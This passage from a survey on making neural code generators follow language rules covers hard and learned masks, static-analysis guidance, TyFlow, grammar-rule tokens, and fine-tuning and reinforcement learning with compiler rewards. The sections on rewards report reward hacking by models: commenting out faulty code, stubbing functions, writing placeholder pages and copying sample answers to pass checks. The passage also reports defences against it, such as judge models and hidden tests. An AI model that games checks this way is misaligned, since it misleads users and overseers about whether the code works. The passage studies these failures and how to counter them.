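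This comparison shows only that a probabilistic grammar is a weak model, not that a generator must choose between obeying rules and writing natural code. The paper does not test the obvious third option, a hard mask on the neural network. The logical machine already had the information this required, since it sorted every possible choice into legal and illegal during training. Setting the probability of undeclared names to zero would have eliminated violations of the declaration rule, as Maddison and Tarlow's filter had done for local variables three years earlier. The mask would also have needed to stop the generator from starting to use a variable when none was in scope, since the generator would then have had no legal name to choose.

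A mask would probably also have worked better with the context vector than without it. The vector improved the network's predictions in general and made its trees more like the training programs, which averaged 6.5 procedures. The trees averaged 4.1 procedures with the plain network and 6.7 with the vector. When a network already assigns high probability to declared names, a mask removes less and so distorts the distribution less.

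### A second network that learns the mask

Bunel, Hausknecht and colleagues (2018) compared a hard mask with a learned one in *Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis*. They used Karel, a teaching language for programs that steer a robot around a grid. The robot can move, turn, and pick up or put down markers. The version in the experiment has loops and conditions but no variables, so a context-free grammar covers all its rules. Its vocabulary has only 52 tokens.

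Each task gives the network five pairs of grids that show the world before and after a program runs. The network has to write a program that produces all five results, and the program is then tested on a sixth, unseen pair. The score is the percentage of tasks on which the most probable program found by beam search gets all six pairs right.

The hand-written mask works like those in earlier sections, but Bunel and colleagues use it in training as well as in generation.

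The learned mask comes from a second LSTM. This network sees only the tokens of the unfinished program and not the grids, so it can learn what Karel programs look like but not what the task requires. For each token t it produces a number xₜ, and the system adds −exp(xₜ) to the main network's score zₜ:

adjusted score = zₜ − exp(xₜ)

The second network can only lower scores, since exp(xₜ) is always positive. Lowering a score by exp(xₜ) multiplies the token's weight in the softmax by e^(−exp(xₜ)). This factor is 0.993 for xₜ = −5, 0.37 for xₜ = 0, and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ for xₜ = 3. A moderate output can therefore rule out a token in practice, although the token's probability never reaches zero.

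The second network learns alongside the main one from the same examples, without a grammar. An additional loss term sums the penalties that the second network gives to tokens in the training programs. Those programs are all valid, so any large penalty on their tokens is a mistake, which this term discourages.

The team trained four versions, each on a million examples and on 10,000. One of them has no mask but a larger main network, with as many parameters as the version with the learned mask. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

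| Version | 1,000,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 71.91 | 12.58 |
| Learned mask | 69.37 | 17.02 |
| Hand-written mask | 72.07 | 9.81 |
| No mask, larger network | 73.67 | 13.14 |

With a million examples, neither mask helped much. The hand-written mask gained 0.16 percentage points, which is at most eight tasks, since the validation and test sets together had 5,000 programs. The learned mask lost 2.5 points. The best use of extra parameters was to enlarge the main network, which had enough examples to learn Karel's small grammar by itself.

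With 10,000 examples, the learned mask was clearly the best and the hand-written mask was the worst of the four. This does not contradict the earlier result that a complete filter cannot lower the pass rate, because that result compares the same network with and without a filter. Here the mask was present during training, so the two networks had learned different things. The comparison also used beam search, which returns a single program instead of sampling in proportion to probability. The published table gives one figure per setting and no spread between training runs, which can differ a lot with so few examples. The comparison did not include a network trained without the mask and given it only for generation, which would have separated these explanations.

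Bunel and colleagues suggest that the learned mask performed better because it had learned more than syntax. It could discourage programs that are valid but unlikely, such as ones with a pointless sequence of moves, whereas a hand-written mask treats every valid token alike.

#### What the learned mask got wrong

To test how much the main network relied on the learned mask, the team switched the mask off in the version trained on a million examples. The share of its most probable programs with correct syntax fell from 100% to 0%. Among the top 100 programs for each task, it fell from 99.79% to 0.04%. The main network had relied entirely on the mask for syntax. Such a network can learn syntax itself, since the version that never had a mask solved 72% of tasks, and all of those programs must have been valid. But a network comes to depend on a component that is present throughout training, even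 if it could have managed without it.

The learned mask came close to perfect validity, at 99.79%, on programs like those in the training data, but it cannot guarantee that the next program will be valid.

The learned mask sometimes allowed an invalid token and sometimes forbade a valid one, and the second mistake is more serious. Suppose the main network gives the correct next token, `pickMarker`, a probability of 95% and an invalid token 0.1%. If the mask wrongly allows the invalid token, its probability stays at about 0.1%, so it is still unlikely to be chosen. If the mask wrongly lowers the score of `pickMarker` by 20, its probability falls from 95% to about one in 25 million. The main network could reverse this only by raising its own score for `pickMarker` by a similar amount, and it has no information about when that is necessary.

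Most of the wrongly forbidden tokens rarely appeared in the training programs. This did little damage on Karel because the same random procedure produced the training and test programs. For users whose requests differ from the training data, the learned mask would behave like the incomplete filters discussed earlier, but nobody could look up which features it leaves out.

### Feeding a static analysis to the network

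Karel has no variables, and Amodio and colleagues' C programs were artificial. *Neural Program Generation Modulo Static Analysis* (Mukherjee, Wen and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea of the context vector to real Java code. The task was to write the whole body of a method, given the rest of its class. Chaudhuri and Reps, who worked on this paper, had also worked on Neural Attribute Machines.

Their generator, called a neurosymbolic attribute grammar or NSG, builds a syntax tree by choosing grammar rules. Before each choice, a static analyser, a tool that examines code without running it, works out facts about the unfinished method and passes them to the network. The most important is the symbol table, which lists the variables in scope and their types. The analyser also passes on the type the method must return, the types a library call expects, which variables still lack a value or have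 not been used, and whether the method has a return statement yet.

One of their examples is a method that takes a file `f` and a string `str` and writes the string to the file. Suppose the network is generating code to create a `FileWriter`. The analyser reports that the constructor can take a `File` and that the symbol table contains `f` of type `File` and `str` of type `String`. The training data contained many cases in which the argument's type matched the expected one, so the network is likely to choose `f`. When the declaration is complete, the analyser adds the new variable to the table, and the network can use it to write `str`.

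The network had 63 million parameters and learned from 1.57 million Java methods. Mukherjee and colleagues compared it with several pretrained models, including CodeGPT, which they trained further on the same Java data, and OpenAI's Codex, which they used as it was because they had no access to its parameters. They also trained a version of their own network without the analyser. The table shows how often the generated code passed some of the checks:

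| Check | CodeGPT | Codex | NSG without analysis | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only declared variables | 90.94 | 88.62 | 19.78 | 99.82 |
| No type errors | 88.10 | 91.42 | 13.56 | 97.08 |
| Has a return statement | 99.57 | 98.44 | 99.92 | 97.10 |
| No unused variables | 97.64 | 96.82 | 24.29 | 93.84 |
| Parses | 97.08 | 96.41 | 100 | 100 |
| Passes all checks | 67.73 | 47.49 | 12.87 | 86.41 |

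(All figures are percentages. The first two rows count individual uses of variables, so one method can score 80%.)

NSG's methods also resembled the originals more. For 26% of methods, at least one of NSG's ten attempts had exactly the same syntax tree as the original, ignoring variable names, compared with 15% for the best pretrained model. This matters because a generator could pass every check with trivial code. When asked for a method that reads a line from a file, CodeGPT wrote one that returned a string containing only a line break, while NSG's version read from the class's existing file reader and handled the possible error.

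The comparison favoured NSG in some ways. NSG covers only part of Java, while the pretrained models had to handle all of it, and Codex had no training on this data set. The drop from 86% with the analyser to 13% without it also exaggerates how hard scope is to learn. The team had randomly mapped each variable to one of a fixed set of slots, so its name gave no clue to its role, and without the symbol table the network often had to guess which slots were in use. CodeGPT, which worked with ordinary Java and ordinary names, used declared variables 91% of the time.

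GNN2NAG, another system in the study, provides a better test of learning against computing. It also uses an attribute grammar, but a neural network learns the attribute values from data. Only 17% of its methods passed every check. Yet when the systems were given the beginning of a real method and had to predict the next symbol, GNN2NAG was right 81% of the time, NSG 74% and CodeGPT 89%. Computing the values gave an advantage only when the system generated a whole method and had to build on its own earlier choices.

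#### Dependence on the analyser

Mukherjee and colleagues also deliberately broke the analyser in several ways. When it could no longer report the types that library calls return, the share of calls whose result had the right type fell from 98% to 18%. Use of declared variables, a seemingly unrelated rule, also fell from 99.8% to 72.5%, and exact matches fell from 26% to 10%. Hiding which variables were still unused lowered the score on the unused-variable check from 93.8% to 91.1% and had almost no other effect.

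Like the main network in the Karel experiment, NSG became dependent on its helper, in this case the analyser. A developer therefore needs the analyser to be as reliable in use as it was in training, including on code that imports libraries the analyser cannot find.

Leaving facts out of training altogether had a milder effect. With half of the surrounding class hidden, removing the declared return type and the return-statement flag lowered the share of return statements with the right type from 92% to 77%. The network could still infer much of what it needed from the symbol table. A few well-chosen facts may therefore be enough for the network to follow rules that the designers did not think of.

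### What has to run during generation

Apart from the weakest version of the Neural Attribute Machine, each of these designs needs something besides the main network while it writes. Karel's learned mask needs only a second network that learned from the same examples, so it is still a purely learned constraint. The others need hand-written software:

| Design | What runs beside the main network | Guarantee |
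|---|---|---|
| Neural Attribute Machine, extra loss only | Nothing | None for the declaration or type rule |
| Neural Attribute Machine with context vector | Software that tracks declarations and types | None for the declaration or type rule |
| Karel with learned mask | A second network | None |
| Karel with hand-written mask | A syntax checker | Correct syntax in every finished program |
| NSG | A static analyser | Correct syntax, but not correct names or types |

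If software already tracks a simple rule, it's hard to see why a designer wouldn't use it as a filter. NSG receives a flag that shows whether the method has a return statement, but 2.9% of the methods it generates still lack one. A filter could use the same flag to stop the generator from ending a method before it has a return statement, as the TypeScript filter of Mündler and colleagues does. It could likewise use the symbol table to rule out undeclared variables completely.

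Guidance makes more sense for rules that are hard to enforce on an unfinished program. In the earlier TypeScript example, the type filter had to search for operations that lead from `age`, a number, to a string. A network with guidance needs only two facts, that `age` is a number and that the position requires a string. If the analyser is wrong about one of them, the right program becomes less likely but not impossible. Mukherjee and colleagues chose guidance for a related reason. When a generator passes hard requirements down a growing tree, those requirements can conflict, and the system then has to discard its work.

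### Writing typing decisions instead of text

*TyFlow* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines guidance with a hard check. Its network repeatedly chooses which typing rule to apply, rather than writing program text, and these choices determine both a program and a proof that its types are correct.

For example, given a request for a function that returns its Boolean input unchanged, applied to `true`, TyFlow starts with the goal "some program of some type" and proceeds as follows.

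1. The network chooses the rule for applying a function. The system replaces the goal with two new ones, a function and an argument of the type that the function accepts.
2. For the first goal, the network chooses the rule for defining a function. The new goal is the function's body, in which a parameter is now in scope.
3. The network chooses the rule for using a variable, names the parameter `x` and gives it the type `bool`. The body is now `x`.
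4. The remaining goal has become "an argument of type `bool`", and the network chooses `true`.

At each step, TyFlow's network takes the current goal and the request as input, much as a Neural Attribute Machine takes its context vector. The system also tests each decision and drops any that cannot satisfy the typing rules. Huang and colleagues prove that, for the type system they implement, every program TyFlow completes is well typed (soundness) and it can generate every well-typed program (completeness).

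The paper presents this as a way for the model to internalise type reasoning. Its own experiments give most of the credit to the check. They used SuFu, a small functional language with only 290 available programs, and CodeT5, a model with 220 million parameters. This table adds the parts of TyFlow one at a time:

| Version | Did not compile (%) | Solved at first attempt (%) | Solved within ten attempts (%) |
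|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 writing text | 83.10 | 24.14 | 32.76 |
| Typing decisions, no checks | 74.26 | 24.14 | 36.21 |
| With syntax check | 72.13 | 27.59 | 36.21 |
| With type check | 0 | 37.93 | 43.10 |
| With current goal as input | 0 | 37.93 | 46.55 |

Training on typing decisions alone left nearly three quarters of programs with errors that stopped them from compiling. The type check removed all of these errors and produced most of the gain in solved tasks. Adding the current goal to the input solved two more of the 58 tasks in the test set.

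Having the model write out its type reasoning as ordinary text did not remove the need for the check either. CodeT5's SuFu programs failed to compile 64% of the time when it wrote the typing rules before the program and 57% of the time when it wrote them afterwards.

There is still some evidence that the new representation helps beyond filtering. Huang and colleagues found that ordinary CodeT5 with rejection sampling solved 31.0% of SuFu tasks on the first attempt and only 32.8% within ten, well below TyFlow. They treat rejection sampling as equivalent to a filter, but the two give different distributions, as an earlier section explained, and TyFlow's beam search also replaces rejected candidates with better ones. A type filter on CodeT5's own beam search would have been a fairer comparison. TyFlow was also first trained on a larger code collection to learn the new format. If the baseline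 was not, part of TyFlow's advantage may come from the additional data.

On a subset of Java, compile errors fell from 38.5% to 3.5% with CodeT5 and from 15.2% to 3.1% with a newer 2-billion-parameter model. The remaining errors involved rules outside the implemented type system, such as the ban on code that can never run. The gain in solved tasks was less certain. CodeT5's first-attempt score rose from 10.45% to 11.94%, and the larger model's score within ten attempts rose from 35.8% to 40.3%. These percentages fit a test set of 67 tasks, which would make the gains one task and about three tasks.

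Supporting each language takes considerable work. Somebody has to supply its syntax and every typing rule, along with a parser and a type checker that can produce proofs, and then retrain the model on the new format. The Java version leaves out anonymous functions, among other features.

### Grammar rules in models that already know the grammar

In 2017 a built-in grammar mainly prevented syntax errors. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Grammar-Based Code Representation*, asked whether it still has any use now that syntax errors are rare. They took two open models, DeepSeek-Coder with 1.3 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion, and added Python's grammar rules to their vocabularies. The resulting models, called GrammarCoder, write a program as a sequence of rules, with ordinary tokens only for names and values. For comparison, the team trained the original models further on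 the same data as plain text. These are the percentages of tasks solved at the first attempt:

| Model | HumanEval, text | HumanEval, grammar rules | MBPP, text | MBPP, grammar rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 43.9 | 63.4 | 61.4 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 50.6 | 63.4 | 60.3 | 64.8 |

The models that wrote code as text made fewer than three syntax errors on these benchmarks, so preventing such errors cannot explain the difference. Liang and colleagues argue that grammar rules make small but important differences easier to see. For example, a Python function might add up a list in a loop and end with `return total`. Indenting that line one level further changes only whitespace, but it moves the line into the loop, so the function returns after the first number. In the tree, the loop gains a statement and the function's main block loses one, so the sequence of rules changes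 in two places.

The gain of 13 to 20 points on HumanEval probably overstates the benefit for a finished product. After instruction tuning, GrammarCoder 1.5B solved 73.2% of HumanEval, almost the same as the 72.5% solved by OpenCoder, a text model of equal size. But OpenCoder was trained on over 900 billion tokens, while GrammarCoder was trained on only about 10 billion in the new format, in addition to its base model's earlier training. Nobody has shown that the advantage holds in models hundreds of times larger, and converting all the training data for such a model would take a lot of work.

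### Passing analysis results to large models

A large language model can read an analyser's findings as text, so developers can supply them without changing the model's architecture. The Rust checker of Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues gives the model compiler messages in this way. Other recent systems do the same for security rules. These rules suit guidance because code with a security hole usually compiles, and because analysers often raise false alarms that would make a hard filter block good code.

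*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) tests two ways of passing a static analyser's warnings to the model. When the analyser raises an alert, the system goes back to an earlier point in the program, inserts the warning either as a comment in the code or in the user's message, and has the model continue from there. This guidance took between 0.9 and 1.9 times as many output tokens as generation without it, while repair loops took up to 24.1 times as many. The guidance worked best for rules with a local fix. Two Qwen2.5 models often failed when the fix meant restructuring the code.

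The main danger was that when a warning from the analyser contradicted the task, the models tended to follow the warning and break the program. The paper therefore recommends removing warnings that conflict with the task before the model sees them, which requires a way to recognise such conflicts.

A false alarm does less harm if the system can revise the affected code, because it mostly leads to an unnecessary revision. *Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses an analyser that can read programs with gaps and marks tokens for the model to revise. With Dream-Coder 7B, this raised the share of secure programs from 54.7% to 80.7% on one benchmark, and the share that were both secure and working from 14.7% to 24.7%. Generation took 6.1% longer. Two ordinary analysers, Bandit and Semgrep, raised the share of secure programs only to 62.7% and added 36% and 288% to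 the running time. The new analyser still cannot guarantee a secure program, and nearly one in five failed the security check.

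## Training language models to respect the rules

Most general-purpose language models have no built-in symbol table or typing rules, so they have to learn a programming language's rules from data, in up to three stages. Developers first pretrain the model on huge amounts of code. They may then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of programs that a compiler and tests have checked. The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own programs and training makes the ones with a high reward more likely.

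### What a model learns from sheer volume

During pretraining, the loss rises wherever the model gives the real next token a low probability, so a program of 1,000 tokens supplies 1,000 corrections, each tied to a specific token. Zhao contrasts this with a pass-or-fail reward, which carries a single bit and does not show where the fault is. Projects also share many idioms and structures, so what a model learns from one helps with others.

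The amount of code available for training varies enormously between languages. Samaraweera, Supun and Perera (2026) point out in *Selective Left-Shift* that CodeNet, a large collection of solutions to programming problems, has 3.2 million programs in Python but only 10,800 in Julia, a language for scientific computing. Ballerina, a language for connecting online services, hardly appears in training data.

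Recent compile-failure rates range from about 1% to over 60%:

| Task | Model | Did not compile (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Contest problems in C++ | GPT-oss 120B | about 1 |
| Short TypeScript functions | Qwen2.5 32B | 1.9 |
| Short Julia functions | Qwen3 8B | 45.9 |
| Rust translation and changed libraries | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.3 Codex, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 46–68 |

The C++ figure comes from Nogueira and colleagues, who found 102 compile errors when GPT-oss made five attempts at each of 1,651 problems. Biagiola and colleagues measured the TypeScript rate, Samaraweera and colleagues the Julia rate, and Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues the Rust rates. The tasks and models differ too much for a strict comparison, but the last row shows that even strong models often fail on large tasks and unfamiliar library versions.

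The number of compile errors also depends on the programming language. On the same set of problems, Nogueira and colleagues counted 23,416 programs that did not compile in Rust, 12,304 in C, 9,953 in C++ and 6,996 in Java. They attribute Rust's high count to its stricter compile-time checks. In *Beyond Pass Rate* (2026), compile errors were the leading cause of rejection for every open model tested, but they made up a smaller share of rejections for the better models.

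*No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) reports the share of tasks solved in rare languages, not the compile rate. Open models solved more than half of the tasks in 20 of 30 tests on R, Lua, Haskell, Julia and Racket, so moderately rare languages are no longer a great obstacle. In Gleam and MoonBit, which have almost no public code, the four models in the study solved between 0% and 20% of tasks, averaging 9%.

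### Why a filter adds less to a well-trained model

If a model learns the rules from examples, a filter should matter less as the number of examples grows. Roy, Thomson and colleagues (2022) tested this in *BenchCLAMP* by fine-tuning five models to translate English into formal languages such as SQL. The models are small and old by current standards, and the largest has 3 billion parameters. Each model trained on 500 examples, 5,000 examples or the full training set, then generated answers with and without a grammar filter. The filter raised accuracy by 2.7 percentage points on average with 500 examples, but by less than one point with the full set.

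These are the accuracies of the largest model, T5-3B, in per cent. The first number in each cell is without the filter and the second is with it.

| Task | 500 examples | 5,000 examples | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar commands (SMCalFlow) | 43.5 → 48.7 | 73.8 → 75.9 | 82.6 → 83.0 |
| Assistant commands (MTOP) | 60.9 → 64.1 | 83.2 → 83.4 | 86.3 → 85.6 |
| Database queries (Spider) | 46.4 → 48.6 | 68.4 → 70.3 | 70.9 → 72.3 |

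More training data helped far more than filtering at decoding time. For calendar commands, going from 500 to 5,000 examples added 30 points, while the filter added at most five.

On Spider, the filter kept more of its value. Its grammar also allows only the table and column names in the relevant database, and these names change from one question to the next. More training examples may not help much with names the model has never seen.

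Gaps in the grammar caused the loss on MTOP. Roy and colleagues derived that grammar from the training data, and it covered only 96.6% of the correct answers in the test set, compared with 99.6% for SMCalFlow. Deriving the grammar from the full training set also overstated the filter's benefit in the tests with little data, because the grammar contained information that the model had not seen. With a grammar derived from only the 500 examples used to train T5-large, the gain on SMCalFlow fell from 3.7 points to 3.0.

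The hand-written mask for Karel likewise added almost nothing after a million training examples. But Roy and colleagues found a filter essential for GPT-3 and Codex, which had only about 20 examples in the prompt and explored many invalid paths without one. A current model is in much the same position when its prompt introduces an in-house format that it wasn't trained on.

### Teaching a rare language with a compiler

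Samaraweera and colleagues taught Julia and Ballerina to Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, in three steps.

1. Larger models, GPT-oss 120B and those behind the coding agent Claude Code, write solutions to general programming problems. A program that fails goes back with the compiler's message or one failed test, as in an ordinary repair loop. Only programs that pass all their tests enter the training set, which has fewer than 1,000 examples per language.
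2. Qwen3-8B trains on these examples with the usual loss for predicting the next token, counted only over the solution and not over the request.
3. For each of about 500 further problems, Qwen3-8B writes eight programs. A compiler and tests score them, and training makes the better ones more likely.

The reward in the third step is

r = r_test + α · r_build, with α below 1.

Here r_test is the share of tests that the program passes. A program that compiles earns a fixed r_build. One that does not compile earns a smaller amount, which shrinks as compiler errors increase. A program also loses reward for leaving out expected parts, such as function definitions. The low weight α keeps working code worth more than code that merely compiles.

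The training algorithm is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which most of the recent studies in this section use. It compares programs written for the same problem by calculating an advantage for each:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose two of the eight programs pass every test, two pass half and four do not compile. If we ignore r_build, the rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, with a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of about 0.415. The advantages are then 1.51, 0.30 and −0.90. If all eight programs get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

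Samaraweera and colleagues fine-tune first because a model that rarely writes a working program in a language produces groups of near-identical failures. They also choose problems of moderate difficulty and skip any group in which no program passes every test, so that training does not reinforce the least bad of eight failed programs.

The next table shows what happened to Qwen3-8B's Julia programs on a translated version of HumanEval, in per cent:

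| Outcome | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not compile | 45.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Crashed while running | 7.5 | 13.8 | 9.4 |
| Gave a wrong answer | 2.5 | 27.7 | 26.4 |
| Correct | 44.0 | 57.9 | 63.5 |

(The paper's main results give 68.6% correct for the final model on this test.)

Fine-tuning alone, on fewer than 1,000 checked programs, raised the share of programs that compile from 54.1% to 99.4%. The share of correct programs rose by only 14 points, and wrong answers became eleven times as common. Filters and repair loops left a similar gap between programs that compile and programs that are correct.

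Reinforcement learning helped most on harder problems. On a set of recent contest tasks, fine-tuning raised the share of correct Julia programs from 9% to 18.8%, and adding reinforcement learning raised it to 39.2%. In Ballerina, fine-tuning raised the score on the easier test from 4.4% to 56.0%. Adding reinforcement learning then lowered that score to 49.7% but raised the score on the harder test from 9.9% to 25.0%.

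Reinforcement learning does not always require fine-tuning first. *Agnostics* (2025) applies it directly to small models to train them to write Lua, Julia, R, OCaml and Fortran. Its version of Qwen3-8B solved 61% of the easier Julia tasks, slightly more than Samaraweera and colleagues achieved with fine-tuning alone. However, *Agnostics* used about ten times as many problems for reinforcement learning as they did, and Qwen3-8B could already write some Julia.

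### Rewards that are too coarse

A compiler reward can also raise the compile rate directly, provided that it distinguishes between failures. *NKI-Agent* (2026) describes using an all-or-nothing reward to train a model to write code for Neuron, Amazon's platform for AI chips. Over 200 training steps, the compile rate stayed at roughly 10% to 15%, and the final model did worse than one trained with fine-tuning alone. The paper suggests that the reward was too sparse, because a program that almost compiled earned no more than one that was completely wrong.

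In *BoT-GRPO*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained small models to write web pages with React, a JavaScript library. To learn more from each failure, their method finds the line named in the compiler message and penalises the tokens on that line most. Tokens one line away receive three quarters of that penalty, those two lines away half, and those three lines away a quarter. The training signal for all other tokens depends only on the score for the whole program, which combines compiler results, a style checker and ratings by another language model.

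With standard GRPO, the compile rate of Qwen2.5-3B stayed near zero for the first 75 training steps and approached 80% only around step 90. With penalties for individual lines, it passed 80% by step 40. The better methods levelled off at 88% to 94%. Yang and colleagues ran most configurations only once, so the exact speed-up is uncertain.

Rewards help more in some languages than in others. *Bootstrapping Niche Multilingual Code Translation via Reinforcement Learning with Execution-Based Verifiable Supervision* (2026) trained Qwen3.5 9B to translate programs between languages, using GRPO with a reward based on running the translated programs. The model's score rose from 9.2% to 67.8% for Perl and from 40.5% to 78.9% for Julia, but it barely changed for Ada (14.1% to 15.8%) and fell for Racket (29.5% to 27.0%). Perhaps the model started with too little knowledge of Ada and Racket for GRPO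 to help, since GRPO can only reinforce what the model already writes occasionally.

### Training a model to suit its filter

Training can also be combined with a filter. Biagiola and colleagues tried to teach two models to avoid the valid programs that the TypeScript type filter forbids, so that the filter would interrupt them less often.

For each model, the researchers chose the tasks on which the filter's type checker had accepted fewer than one in ten of the model's programs. These were 37 HumanEval tasks and 90 MBPP tasks for Gemma 2 2B, and 40 and 94 for Qwen2.5 32B. They then trained the models using GRPO with groups of eight. A program earned a reward of 1 if the type checker accepted it and 0 if not, whether or not it solved the task. To limit forgetting, they trained only a small add-on to each network and penalised large departures from the original model.

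The models did learn the filter's rules. The share of unfiltered programs that the checker accepted rose from 72% to 92% on HumanEval and from 73% to 88% on MBPP. The next table shows the percentage of programs that passed their tests, before and after this training:

| Model and tasks | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, HumanEval | 35.7 → 32.8 | 32.0 → 32.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MBPP | 50.4 → 48.5 | 44.9 → 46.6 |
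| Qwen2.5 32B, HumanEval | 82.3 → 82.0 | 72.3 → 77.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, MBPP | 79.5 → 80.1 | 70.1 → 76.3 |

Training Qwen2.5 32B roughly halved the harm done by the filter. On HumanEval, the gap between filtered and unfiltered programs shrank from 10 points to 4.4, though the trained model still did better with the filter off. Fewer programs ran into a limit (0.4% instead of 3.5%), and the filter crashed less often. For Gemma 2 2B on HumanEval, the gap almost closed, but only because the unfiltered programs got worse.

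The reward explains that decline. In the palindrome task described earlier, Gemma's natural solution calls a helper function defined further down, which the filter rejects. Suppose seven programs in a group of eight do this and are correct, while the eighth uses `isNaN` and is wrong. The seven correct programs earn 0 and the wrong one earns 1. With a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.33, the advantage is 2.65 for the wrong program and −0.38 for each correct one, so training makes the wrong solution more likely.

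Gemma's overall figures fit this account. On HumanEval, its unfiltered compile rate rose from 91.8% to 97.9%, but the share of compiling programs that passed their tests fell from about 39% to 34%. Biagiola and colleagues also blame the reward, which they say favours programs that have correct types but do the wrong thing. Qwen2.5 32B lost almost nothing, perhaps because a stronger model can more often produce a second correct solution that the filter allows.

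The experiment probably overstates how well the training would work on new tasks. Biagiola and colleagues evaluated the models on the full HumanEval and MBPP collections, which include the tasks used in training.

### Rewarding programs that work

The natural remedy is to add test results to the reward. *Let Execution Do the Teaching* (2026) gives partial credit at every stage, while *Towards Reliable C-to-Rust Translation with Rule-Guided Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a stricter scale, which it combines with a separate score for the model's reasoning:

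| Result | Graded reward | Strict reward |
|---|---|---|
| Does not parse | −0.8 | −1 |
| Parses but does not compile | −0.5 | −1 |
| Compiles but passes no test | 0 | −1 |
| Passes half the tests | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Passes all tests | 1 | 1 |

The graded scale lets a weak model improve before it can pass any test. The strict scale gives no extra reward for code that merely compiles, but a model that never passes a test gets the same reward for everything and learns nothing.

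Biagiola and colleagues did not try a reward that includes tests. In the palindrome example, if only programs that pass both the filter and the tests earned a reward of 1, all eight programs would get 0. Training could make progress only once the model happened to define the helper function first. A prompt that asks the model to define it first might produce the first such programs.

Staged rewards have worked elsewhere. *RLPF* (2026) trains a model to write fast programs and scores speed only after the code has compiled and run correctly. On its test set, compile failures fell from 266 to 131 and correct programs rose from 34 to 167.

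#### When there are no tests

Many real repairs come without tests, and an agent can easily cheat a compilation check by commenting out the faulty line or replacing a function with an empty stub, as some agents did during the Bun port. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that fix build failures. When successful compilation was the only reward, the compile rate jumped early in training and then fell back, and the share of correct repairs did not improve.

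The team therefore used three reward levels. A repair earned 0 if it did not compile, 0.5 if it only compiled, and 1 if it compiled and a strong language model, Kimi K2.5, judged it equivalent to the developer's own repair. They also had a model score each step of the agent's work, so that useful edits counted for more than repeated file views. Together with measures to keep technical faults out of the comparison, these changes raised the share of repairs that compiled and matched the developer's from 38.5% to 53.5%.

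Sun, Zhai and colleagues (2025) reverse the order in *CCrepairBench*, which deals with C++ compile errors. A judging model first sorts each repair into one of four classes: a genuine fix, a deletion of the offending code, an excessive change or an invalid fix. Only a genuine fix earns a reward, which is 0.5, plus another 0.5 if it compiles. Deleting code to satisfy the compiler therefore earns nothing, whereas it would earn 0.5 under the three-level scheme. Because no repair earns a reward without the judge's approval, Sun and colleagues compared its decisions with those of human experts and found that it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another.

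When Yang and colleagues used only the compiler and style checker as rewards in the React experiments, about 74% of programs compiled, but the model had learned to write a minimal skeleton followed by repeated or placeholder text, and the pages came out blank. They solved the problem by adding a judge here too, a language model that read the code and rated whether it did the task.

Models can game tests as well. *X-Coder* (2026) reports a manual check of 700 programs from a model whose reward was the share of tests passed. In 60 of them, the model had copied sample answers into the program or made a trivial guess. Hidden tests, which the model could not see, caught 59 of the 60, and the other contained a proper solution as well as the copied answers. Hidden tests are therefore a good defence in evaluation, but training had not stopped the model from writing such programs.

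### What training costs

The computing costs of training a small model are modest. Samaraweera and colleagues spent about $54, including 45 GPU hours at $0.42 each, and put the cost of *Agnostics* at $320, for 104 hours at $3.08. Much of the difference comes from cheaper processors. Reinforcement learning also requires compiling and running every program the model writes. One pass over 500 problems produces 4,000 programs, and a judging model adds at least one call for each program it rates. Larger models need far more computing per program. Unlike filtering, though, training adds no time to generating each program afterward.

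Preparing the examples can take more effort than the training. *NKI-Agent* went through four versions of its fine-tuning data. In the second, 64% of the examples had wrong function names, and the model trained on it scored 8.3%, below the 10.0% it scored before fine-tuning. After the names and the shapes of the data were corrected, the score rose to 15.0%.

Training a model to do one thing can also make it worse at another, as happened with Gemma's unfiltered programs and the easier Ballerina tasks. But *Agnostics* reports that training a model on one programming language did not make it worse at others.

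A trained model also goes out of date. When a library's maintainers publish a change to a function, the compiler enforces it, but the model keeps writing the old call until somebody retrains it or puts the new documentation in its prompt. The high Rust failure rates that Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues report come partly from tasks involving such changes. Similarly, a model trained to suit a filter that doesn't support calls to later functions will keep avoiding those calls even after the filter's developers add support for them.

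A low average error rate also doesn't guarantee that a given program is valid, as the first section explained. After all three training steps, 0.6% of the short Julia programs still did not compile, and finding them requires a compiler.
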